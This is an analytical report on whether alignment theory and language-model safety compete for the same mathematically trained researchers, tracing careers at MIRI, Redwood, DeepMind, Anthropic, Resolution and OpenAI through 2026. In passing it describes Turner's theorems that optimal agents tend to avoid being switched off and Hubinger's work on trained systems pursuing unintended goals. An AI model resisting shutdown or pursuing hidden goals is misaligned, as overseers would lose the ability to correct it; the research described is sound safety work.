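AI systems did much of the preparation. Levine reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were well posed, still unsolved and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking, Sol found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch about programs like FairBot that search only proofs of limited length, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. Employers who expect AI to take over experiments but leave the conceptual work to people should therefore expect it to take over a good deal of theory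 too.

Only two of the eight problems are about agents, the one on FairBot and one on inferring an agent's beliefs about the world from its behavior. The other six concern the mathematics of neural networks, such as how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, or which of several possible solutions training will find. Levine also directs newcomers to ARENA's engineering course and to the Iliad Intensive, a month of full-time theory for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. A mathematician who accepts the invitation could easily end up working on mathematical interpretability or learning theory and never on agent foundations.

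## Careers of mathematically trained researchers who moved into language-model safety

A few people did alignment theory for years and then took up experiments. Their careers show that one person can do both kinds of work, and language-model safety may have drawn each of them away from theory. A mathematician who went straight into language-model safety is weaker evidence that the two fields compete for people, because that person might otherwise have become a professor or a trader.

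### Two reasons for leaving theory

A theorist may leave because a better job has come up elsewhere or because theory has come to look less promising. Only the first is crowding out. Mira, the newcomer in the earlier example, rated theory at 8, language-model safety at 6 and her best job outside both fields at 5. If she lost confidence in theory and lowered its rating to 4, she would move to language-model safety, but if that field did not exist, she would still leave theory and take the outside job.

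The two causes can also combine. Suppose theory falls only to 7, while language-model safety rises to 7.5. Neither change alone would make Mira leave, but together they do. She could truthfully give either one as her reason for leaving.

Most of the evidence on motives comes from people's own accounts of their moves. They may prefer to talk about the research rather than better pay, or about new opportunities rather than a failed project. None of the five researchers below gives pay as a reason, but that is only weak evidence that pay did not matter to them.

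### Theorists who lost confidence

Jan Leike wrote a doctoral thesis about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Leike's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. If program $p$ has length $\ell(p)$ and gives the next observation $x$ a probability of $p(x)$, AIXI's prediction is roughly

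$$\xi(x) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)}\,p(x).$$

AIXI searches through all possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. No computer could do this, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Leike showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

One of the papers in ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan*, written in 2016 with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who both worked at MIRI, clearly belongs to agent foundations. It describes agents similar to AIXI that can model one another and eventually learn to predict what the others will do. AIXI cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI, because it assumes that some program produces its environment, and no program can compute AIXI.

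Leike then went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, intending to concentrate on theory, but left for DeepMind after about six months. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explains that theory had seemed the safest choice in 2012, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Then deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, began to produce striking results, including the Go program AlphaGo. Leike wanted theorems about how much training a network needs, but existing theory suggested that these methods should not work at all. Even in a problem with only two states, a simple approximation can make learning fail. Many clever people had already tried to find a better theory, whereas anyone with a working system could start experimenting on it.

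Leike had said much the same to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He added that theory seemed harder "to me", but he wanted other people to keep working on it.

Progress in AI caused this loss of confidence in theory. Leike moved in about 2017, when language-model safety barely existed. DeepMind's safety team was so small when he joined that all three of the company's founders interviewed him. His early experiments there included teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked more like a backflip. He became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours.

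Leike also told Wiblin and Harris that theory required someone very good at mathematics, and that MIRI's work in particular probably required a doctorate in logic. He said experimental work required linear algebra and statistics but usually not much skill at proving theorems. In 2018, he said, the shortage was much worse for people with doctorates in machine learning. At least one early employer in experimental safety was therefore recruiting mainly from a different group than theory needed.

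Buck Shlegeris also left theory after losing confidence in it, although theory had only ever been part of his work. He has a computer science degree, attended a programming bootcamp at 19, and joined MIRI in 2017. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, from November 2019, he said that half of his work there was recruitment and outreach, and the other half was mostly confidential research that involved both mathematics and programming. He also managed a scheme in which MIRI paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. MIRI, the main organisation for agent foundations, was thus helping people acquire experimental skills well before 2022.

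Buck Shlegeris has done experimental work since mid-2021 at Redwood Research, a small safety organisation that he now runs (Redwood Research, *Buck Shlegeris*). In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt explain that MIRI had by then largely given up on the big research project Shlegeris had been working on. He and some colleagues were busy with something else, which they dropped in favour of experiments. Language-model safety gave him new work, but it did not cause the theoretical project to fail.

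Shlegeris's mathematical skills were less useful than he had expected. Redwood took up interpretability partly because he thought he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers this a poor reason and thinks Redwood should have run many simple experiments instead. Redwood's researchers did use the mathematics to develop a way of scoring how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, and they were shaken to find that several published explanations scored badly. If MATS's interpretability mentors do prefer strong mathematicians, that preference could still be right, because knowing a lot of mathematics may help even if inventing more of it does not.

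### Theorists with mixed reasons

Alex Turner spent most of 2018 to 2022 on theory, mainly as a doctoral student. One project was to define an agent's power mathematically. For an agent in state $s$, Turner's definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is one of many possible goals, and $V^*_R(s)$ is how well the agent could do by that goal if it acted perfectly from now on. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for where the agent already is. The agent's power is the average of this difference over all the goals, scaled using $\gamma$, the weight the agent gives to the future. A switched-off agent has little power because it can achieve hardly anything. Turner, whose thesis contains 281 theorems, proved that in many settings, for most goals, it is optimal to keep options open, which usually means not being switched off.

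In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, a less mathematical account in which people and AI systems have many motives, and different situations bring out different ones. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Turner as a postdoc there that October. By the end of the year Turner had switched to experiments.

Turner has given several reasons for the move. AI was advancing quickly, and Turner wanted to make a concrete difference and was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, formerly of MIRI, advised that the way to win people over to a theory was to use it to do something they could not do. Turner has also described being burned out and feeling that more theory mattered less while nobody had tested its basic assumptions on real systems.

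The first important result came within weeks, in January 2023. Turner was studying a network that guided a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. Let $h$ be the network's internal activity at one layer. Turner recorded it with and without the cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference while the network was running:

$$h' = h - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}).$$

In 2023, Alex Turner's team altered the internal activations of a neural network trained to guide a simulated mouse through a maze to cheese, and the mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The team soon used a similar method on a language model, and by November Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The idea for the maze experiment came from shard theory, an account of how training shapes an agent's values, so some of the theoretical work carried over. Turner had also published tests of earlier ideas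 in simulated environments in 2020, and so needed much less retraining than a pure mathematician would.

Turner's case is hard to classify. Shard theory contradicts an assumption behind the power theorems, that a trained agent's goal is simply its reward, so Turner had started to doubt the earlier mathematics before leaving theory. None of Turner's stated reasons involves a job offer, and the maze experiments did not depend on a large field of language-model safety. But Turner wanted to make a concrete difference, and that must have been easier in a fast-growing field.

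Thomas Kwa made a similar move after a much shorter time in theory. In September 2022 Kwa joined a small MIRI team that wanted to understand idealised goal-directed thinking. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, advised the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, recounts how the team repeatedly took up problems and dropped them after a few days or months because they seemed intractable or irrelevant. By March 2023 Kwa had concluded that the project was producing too few concrete problems, and cut back to quarter-time. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

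When Kwa left that September, the next step was to look for projects in interpretability or AI control, which had seen "an explosion of really good work lately". No particular job had drawn Kwa away, since Kwa had lost confidence six months earlier and was still looking for collaborators. Kwa would have left sooner if Shlegeris's criticisms of the project had come earlier. Raemon, who asked some of the questions, worried that people commonly find alignment theory hopeless and drift into machine learning because progress is easier there. Wentworth gives a similar explanation of how newcomers end up on easier problems.

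### A theorist whom better opportunities drew away

Evan Hubinger is the clearest case of machine-learning work drawing talent away from alignment theory. Hubinger's CV lists a 2019 degree in mathematics and computer science, software jobs at Google, Yelp and Ripple, and theoretical research with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. Hubinger then spent three years at MIRI and announced the move to Anthropic in January 2023, in *Why I'm joining Anthropic*.

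Hubinger wrote that moving from MIRI to Anthropic did not reflect any substantive change in beliefs about AI safety. Hubinger thought that language models were becoming quite frightening and that it would be valuable to be "closer to the action". Hubinger planned to split time between theory and experiments, and expected working near current models to improve both. Hubinger was drawn to what Anthropic could offer, as MIRI had no frontier models of its own.

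It is less clear how much theory lost. If Hubinger carried out the plan, the loss was half of one full-time researcher, or about 3 per cent of the 17 FTEs that McAleese counted in agent foundations for 2022. The loss could be larger, since Hubinger now leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods. But Hubinger's theoretical work was never typical of agent foundations. MATS's *Evan Hubinger* gives "Risks from Learned Optimization" as an example of very theoretical research. That paper, on whether training a system for one goal could produce one that pursues another, relies more on conceptual argument than on theorems, so a strict definition of an alignment theorist might exclude Hubinger.

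The job at MIRI might not have lasted much longer anyway. By mid-2024 its leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting the work, according to a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Hubinger also thought MIRI's hiring standards were too high. If so, suitable replacements were available, and theoretical research lost more from MIRI's refusal to hire them than from one researcher leaving.

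### Mathematicians who came from elsewhere, and people who moved towards theory

Many mathematically trained people in language-model safety never worked on alignment theory. Neel Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge, and Sam Marks, who has a doctorate in it from Harvard, both became known for experimental research on the inner workings of language models. Jacob Tsimerman, also a mathematician, moved to OpenAI in 2026 to work on safety. Their careers show that mathematical skills are useful in language-model safety, but are not evidence that they would otherwise have worked on alignment theory.

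In December 2021 Redwood taught machine learning to about 40 people for three weeks. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that one of them, a very young and successful trader, warned the organisers that he was unlikely to give up his high salary for AI safety. He now works on safety at an AI company. If he hadn't moved into language-model safety, he would probably have stayed in finance rather than gone into alignment theory.

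Other people have moved towards theory. Christiano worked with Leike and others on training AI systems from human preferences, then returned to theory by founding ARC. Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in mathematics, ran experiments at OpenAI and later joined ARC. Both returned to mathematics after doing experiments, when there was a theoretical programme they believed in. ARC is tiny, so few others could have followed them.

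Some engineers have also become theorists. Soares was a software engineer at Google before becoming the main author of most of MIRI's agent foundations agenda. Vanessa Kosoy, who has a mathematics degree, has worked as an algorithm engineer. Sam Eisenstat worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically and then joined MIRI to study logic and reasoning, but Eisenstat had already done research in mathematical logic at university and might be better described as a mathematician who returned to mathematics. Hubinger and Shlegeris had both programmed before they did any theory.

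Engineers like these are very rare among all engineers, but this is weak evidence about whether others could do theory, because agent foundations has never had more than a few dozen jobs. Even if engineers had filled every one, almost no engineers would have become theorists. They are not especially rare among theorists. Three of the 13 people researching MIRI's agendas in 2016 (Soares, Kosoy and the data scientist Ryan Carey) had worked in software or data. A better test would be how often engineers applied for theory posts and how often they succeeded.

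### What became of MIRI's researchers of 2016

Judging how common moving is requires a list drawn up before anybody knew who would move, because a list of people who all moved leaves out those who stayed. MIRI (2016) provides such a list in its August strategy update, which names the researchers on each of its two programmes. Six were to work on agent foundations and five on a newer agenda, which used theory to study systems like those machine learning was producing. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, would divide their time between research and writing. That makes 13 people, excluding two who were working with Benya Fallenstein on a software project.

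Most of the 13 were recent arrivals. MIRI had only three full-time researchers when it drafted the agent foundations agenda, according to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*. Not all of the 13 were employees in August 2016, since Abram Demski was still finishing a doctorate and Carey was due to start in September.

The best later source for most of them is MIRI's *Our Team*, a staff list that was still online in December 2024.

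| Last known position | Agent foundations | Machine-learning agenda | Soares and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| On MIRI's later list | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| At a university | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The five theorists on the later list are Demski, Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Kosoy. Stuart Armstrong, from the machine-learning agenda, is listed as a research associate and co-founder of the company Aligned AI. Critch had moved to CHAI by 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined how AI research could take account of risks to humanity's survival. The four people whose later positions are unknown are Carey, Kaya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Taylor.

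None of the nine people with known positions had clearly moved into language-model safety. Armstrong's case is the least certain, because a company working on alignment could do either kind of research. If Armstrong and all four people whose positions are unknown had moved, that would be 5 of 13, or 38 per cent. At most one of the six who were working on agent foundations could have moved.

People working on agent foundations were also much more likely to remain on MIRI's list than those on the machine-learning agenda. If the two groups had been equally likely to stay, a difference at least this large in favour of agent foundations would occur about one time in fifteen. The difference fits the idea that people strongly committed to pure theory are hard to draw away. But people who leave MIRI may still work on theory. Levine reports that Critch, for example, was still correcting theorems about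 cooperating programs in 2026.

The later list is weak evidence of what people were doing, because it still described Demski as completing a doctorate that should have ended by early 2017, and MIRI had stopped supporting agent foundations by mid-2024. Some theorists did stay on the staff, however. Longterm Wiki's copy of MIRI's staff list from about spring 2026 has both Benya Fallenstein and Eisenstat under research. Eisenstat had worked on deep learning at Google and could presumably have found a job in language-model safety instead.

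The choice of year also affects the result. Shlegeris and Hubinger joined MIRI after August 2016, so a list from early 2020 would have included both. The members of Kwa's team started even later. Of the six people eventually on the team, Kwa planned to move to experiments and Peter Barnett moved to AI governance research, according to MIRI. It is unknown what the other four did next. Newer theorists may have been more likely to leave than those of 2016, which would fit the evidence that switching gets harder as a career progresses, but six people are too few to establish this.

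### Why well-known careers mislead

Hubinger, Leike, Shlegeris and Turner are well known partly because their moves succeeded. A theorist who spent a year learning to train neural networks, published nothing and then took an ordinary programming job would be very hard to find. Nobody has counted the attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and these four cases can't show that theorists easily become excellent experimenters.

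Yams and colleagues also list Hubinger, Shlegeris and Turner as examples of connectors, so the three probably have a wider range of skills than most theorists. Someone whose only strength is proving theorems might find it much harder to move into language-model safety. Shlegeris had a computer science degree and years of programming experience, yet he thinks Redwood's first experimental project went badly. The project trained a classifier to stop a language model from adding injuries to the stories it continued, and Redwood at first presented the results too favourably. Shlegeris says he should have begun with a project that took a month. People know about these mistakes because he stayed in the field and became prominent enough to discuss them on a four-hour podcast.

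Failed attempts at theory are just as hard to see. Kwa published an unusually frank account of one, but most people who try agent foundations for a few months probably never write about it. If they later run experiments, their biographies may mention only those, so some people who seem never to have done theory may have tried it and given up.

Career histories are least informative about people who would have become theorists but never started. For example, a mathematics student in 2023 might have joined an interpretability group but would have applied to MIRI if no such group had been hiring. The student's CV would list a mathematics degree followed by work on language models, much like Nanda's or Marks's, and would not show that language-model safety had diverted the student from theory.

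## What researchers did when posts closed and opened, 2017 to 2026

Career histories record only the jobs people took, so sudden changes in the number of jobs are better evidence of how people respond when their options change. If theorists lose their posts while experimental jobs are plentiful, those with little preference between the two kinds of work should switch. If well-paid theory posts appear, some experimenters should move into theory. Theory posts both closed and opened between 2017 and 2026, though each change involved few people.

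### MIRI's turn to engineering

MIRI had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013. In 2017, according to its later strategy update, it kept its theorists but moved its main effort to research that involved much more engineering. Shlegeris joined that year. Much of the new research was confidential, so outsiders know little about who else joined or what they did.

MIRI's theorists could therefore have switched to engineering unusually easily, without changing employer or colleagues. Few seem to have switched permanently. Demski, Garrabrant and Kosoy, three of the six people MIRI assigned to agent foundations in 2016, were all still doing theory well after the engineering programme ended. But a theorist could have spent a year or two on the confidential work and then gone back to theory without any public record of it.

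Theory could lose research time even if no theorist moved. Soares and Yudkowsky put their main efforts into the new programme, and they might otherwise have spent some of that time on agent foundations. But language-model safety cannot have caused any such loss, because it barely existed in 2017.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed". For the next two years MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. It made no effort to expand the agent foundations team, which stayed the same size. By McAleese's count, MIRI employed 10 of the 17 full-time-equivalent staff in agent foundations at that time, so its decision alone could have stopped most of the field from growing, however many good candidates there were.

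People who had come for the engineering could now go to Redwood, where Shlegeris and some colleagues began running experiments in 2021. MIRI helped set up an office that Redwood shared with other groups, and it often advised researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they did not obviously fit MIRI's own, much more unusual research. MIRI was thus sending people into language-model safety. Most of them would not have met its standards for theorists, which Hubinger thought too high, so theoretical research lost few potential recruits when they went.

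### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years, a short time for agent foundations, which produces results slowly.

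Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the same update, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning in the long run. She wanted more experimental researchers, and wanted the theorists' experience applied to frameworks for safety standards. MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but they parted ways with the team in June 2024.

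Language models had contributed to this decision, but research on making them safe had not. MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, and it did not replace its theorists with experimenters. The theorists lost their posts because MIRI stopped believing that the work could succeed in time, not because experimenters crowded them out.

In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* about having been out of a job for a little over a month. Demski had applied for grants and jobs but had not yet secured funding, and had started collecting donations from the public. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised continuing roughly the same research, which Demski mainly expected to do. The research is about when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the properties that make it safe, a special case of when one intelligence can trust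 another.

Garrabrant and others also continued to work independently. Some former members of the team tried to raise money together through a new network, but it received only small amounts, and they went back to applying for funding individually. Eisenstat may have kept a post at MIRI during these years, since MIRI's staff list still included Eisenstat in about spring 2026.

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant reunited at Resolution, a new nonprofit in Berkeley. Their team of five also includes Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen, who announced it in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The group intends to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, and its first projects are on what concepts are, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

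### Why they stayed in theory

At first sight this is strong evidence that theorists and experimenters belong to separate pools. Language-model safety was hiring throughout these two years, and people without a secure salary had good reason to consider it. But they could have stayed for more than one reason, as the earlier model of job choice shows. Suppose that losing a post lowers the value of doing theory by $d$, because grants pay less and run out sooner. A theorist whose switching cost is $c$ will still prefer theory to language-model safety if $V_T - d > V_L - c$, which is the same as

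$$(V_T - V_L) + c > d.$$

The left side is the sum of the person's preference for theory and the difficulty of switching. Staying shows that the two together outweigh the loss, but not how large either is. Demski had been doing agent foundations since at least 2016, so retraining might have been too difficult even if experiments had become almost as attractive as theory. The advice Demski received also fits this explanation, since people with eight years' experience in one subject are usually most useful in it.

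It is also unclear whether any of the three was offered a job running experiments. Demski does not say what kinds of jobs the applications were for. Employers in 2024 mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly, and might have made few offers to someone who had spent years proving theorems.

The three are not a fair sample of theorists either. Some colleagues who were more willing to leave, such as Hubinger, had already left before 2024. A search that starts with Resolution's team finds only people who stayed in theory, because anyone who lost a theory post in 2024 and then left theory would not be on the team. Even if the three were a random sample, the fact that all of them stayed would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true switching rate of up to 63 per cent.

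Gillen's announcement suggests another reason why such people are hard to attract. Gillen thinks agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally puts delaying superintelligence ahead of any technical research. Leike took up experiments because AI was progressing rapidly, but rapid progress gives someone with Gillen's view no reason to switch from theory to experiments, which would probably also come too late.

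Gillen also wants the team to be motivated by curiosity, which gives researchers a further reason to stay, and warns that without it they easily slip away from the deepest confusions.

Several experienced theorists wanted to continue but could not easily find funding, so in 2024 the field was short of posts rather than people, at least for people at that level. If another experienced theorist had left for language-model safety that summer, someone else could have used that person's funding.

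### Resolution's new posts

Resolution is an example of the opposite case, in which theory suddenly has money. It began under the name Sequent, when the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute joined with Timaeus, a small group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Several of the founders already combined theory and experiment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind and had done theoretical work on debate. Daniel Murfet had left a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory.

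Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to expect that it will behave safely. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. Resolution intends to prove this under simplifying assumptions, and to run experiments that bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove it for neural networks. The plan needs people who can prove theorems and people who can train models, and it works best if they understand each other.

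Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. It obtained a grant of $108 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, plus up to $52 million more depending on its hiring success and its need for computing power. The funder apparently thought that finding enough good people might be difficult. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, whereas some of MIRI's former theorists had spent two years putting together small grants.

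McAleese's list for 2025 had 12 full-time equivalents in agent foundations and theoretical AI safety combined. Even if only a quarter of Resolution's staff worked on theory, those 10 to 20 people could double the field. If theory and language-model safety share much of their talent pool, some of the new theorists should come from language-model safety.

So far, the people taking these posts have mostly come from theory itself or from work between theory and engineering. Resolution named seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the British institute, and none came directly from an AI company. At least three of the five people on the agent foundations team were already working in that field, so the team has added at most two people to it and has mainly given its members salaries and colleagues.

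This is weak evidence about newcomers, who are the most likely to be undecided between the two fields. Resolution does not plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and Gillen's team will take interns and junior staff only after it has hired more experienced people. Resolution thinks funders already find it hard to spend their money because too few experienced researchers are available to found new groups, and it worries that its own hiring will make this worse. Yet its learning theory team reportedly had more applicants than it could handle. This could be because few of the many people who want to do theory are ready to lead it. In that case, money alone will not create many posts for beginners until there are more people to supervise them.

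Resolution advertises separately to theorists who agree that alignment must move quickly and to experimenters and engineers who agree that it needs more rigour. Evidently it expects theorists to hesitate about the pace and experimenters to hesitate about the mathematics. But both can apply for the same research scientist posts, so it does not treat them as entirely different professions. The proportion of those posts that go to people who previously ran experiments at AI companies would be a useful measure of how easily experimenters can fill the same roles as theorists. Pay will affect that proportion, because Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit and university rates but cannot match the equity that AI companies give their staff.

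The founders also say they did not join an AI company because they believe safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who join to try something else find it hard to resist urgent work on current systems. If so, a theorist can end up spending time on language-model safety without changing jobs, and a survey of job titles would miss it. The founders had to justify starting a new organisation, so they had a motive to describe the companies this way. But they expect the same pull towards urgent work inside Resolution, where experimenters and theorists will work side by side.

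It will be hard to measure the effect of money from Resolution's hiring, because AI systems had also improved. The founders acted in 2026 partly because these systems had become good enough to help with mathematical research. Gillen's team joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up its work. An experimenter who moves to Resolution in 2027 might be responding to the salary, or to the prospect of getting results in months that used to take years.

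### Grants and posts for people from other fields

Before founding Resolution, the British team ran the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research by people who can stay in their existing jobs. When Irving (2025) announced the fund, it had more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. He particularly invited people who study the mind and the brain to apply. The fund later grew to £30 million, which would pay for 300 researcher-years at £100,000 each, although the money also covers experimental research.

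The size of the fund does not show how many recipients were new to alignment. If applicants behaved like the medical researchers Myers studied, most came from neighbouring subjects. A complexity theorist, for example, could work on debate using much the same methods as before. Without the grant they would probably have stayed in complexity theory, so funding them adds a researcher to alignment without taking one from language-model safety. Evidence of movement between theory and experiment would have to come from recipients who were already in the field.

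Some mathematicians seem to have stayed out of AI safety because they did not know where to start. In late 2025 the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran its *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* for almost six weeks, on the grounds that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but could not see a clear way in. Younger researchers can now apply for some longer contracts, such as the two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety that the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* in Toronto advertises with an organisation called Principles of Intelligence.

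Cryptographers have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to apply their field's approach to AI safety. Cryptography progressed by defining vague ideas such as secrecy exactly, then inventing methods that provably meet those definitions. RESI also plans to study whether guarantees survive when people combine several systems, and to prove that some goals are impossible. Finding the right definition is also the central task in agent foundations, so cryptographers may have the skill that theorists consider scarcest. But RESI's founders have chosen to apply it to designing safe systems rather than studying the nature of agents, so more mathematical work on safety does not necessarily mean more work on agent foundations.

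### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He took leave from the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026).

Some of Tsimerman's reasons concern mathematics. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they would train for may not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) portrays him as someone who loves solving hard problems before anyone else does and doubts that the work will mean as much if machines always solve them first. These concerns had made his old career less attractive to him, regardless of what OpenAI offered.

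Tsimerman's other reasons concern the danger of AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. He regards safety as the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning lab, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. A high salary probably did not motivate him. He has not mentioned pay as a reason, and after working for two investment firms as a graduate student, he decided he preferred the freedom of research.

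Tsimerman seems to have decided to work on AI safety before he chose an employer. By the time of the award, he had already shifted his research towards AI safety and was organising events to prepare mathematicians for the changes ahead. Without OpenAI's offer, he would probably have worked on safety elsewhere, quite possibly on theory, given his training. His hiring is therefore more likely to have taken someone away from alignment theory than the hiring of a mathematician who had never thought about AI safety before a company approached them.

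But the work he describes is largely theory. He wants to study AI using the exact language and verification methods of mathematics. One aim is to understand how systems of many AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways. Another, which he described to Be Giant for *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, is to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The second aim would be mathematical interpretability, while the proofs about agents would be close to agent foundations. If he does what he plans, he will be an alignment theorist employed by a company that makes language models. Resolution's founders would warn him that more urgent work may get in the way.

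Alignment theory was clearly an option for him. The podcast TOE interviewed him ten days after the award, and the episode's links include Levine's list of safety problems for mathematicians and the British institute's website. Less than seven weeks after the award, he announced his own theory institute.

Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and will be its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The professors will learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. The institute will run seminars and working groups like a university department, starting with existing theory. Its first full semester begins in January 2027.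 It is unclear how Tsimerman will divide his time between the institute and OpenAI.

Thirty people working for one semester would do 10 to 15 person-years of work, about as much as all the alignment theorists on McAleese's list do in a year. Most of the professors will presumably keep their university posts, so they can try the subject without giving up their jobs. Some may find that they prefer experiments once they are working alongside people who run them. Because the professors will have seen both kinds of work, their later choices would be unusually good evidence about whether the two draw on the same people.

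Tsimerman has kept arguing for mathematics since he joined OpenAI. In an article of 30 November, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. His job at an AI company is not enough reason to count him as a loss to theory.

### Where other mathematicians went

Most of the other mathematicians who joined AI companies seem to have gone there to do mathematics or science. Vanderbilt University's *Prof. Alex Lupsasca begins research with OpenAI for Science* (2025) announced that Lupsasca, who teaches physics and mathematics there, was joining a team that applies AI to research. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reported that a former student of Tsimerman's works at Anthropic and used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the 87-year-old Jacobian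 conjecture. If these people had been potential alignment theorists, alignment theory would have lost them to work on AI's abilities rather than to language-model safety.

Many leading mathematicians have stayed in their posts. OpenAI approached several of them about forming an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, take no payment for advising AI companies. They first considered how OpenAI should release a large number of new results. OpenAI published 372 results on 6 October 2026, as Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* describes. AGMAI aims to protect mathematics and the people who do it, and does not advise the companies on the dangers of AI in general.

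Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to plan for their subject's future. They formed five working groups on topics such as publishing, computer-checked proof and collaboration with AI companies, but none specifically on safety. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) includes safety in one of its seven main recommendations, as one of several aims for partnerships between universities, industry and government. Although these mathematicians were thinking hard about AI, they gave most of their attention to the survival of their own profession.

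Worsening prospects in pure mathematics affect thousands of people, far more than any event at MIRI or Resolution did. Alignment theory and language-model safety could both grow by recruiting from this group without taking people from each other, but theory has few experienced leaders, so it could probably absorb only a small number of mathematicians quickly.
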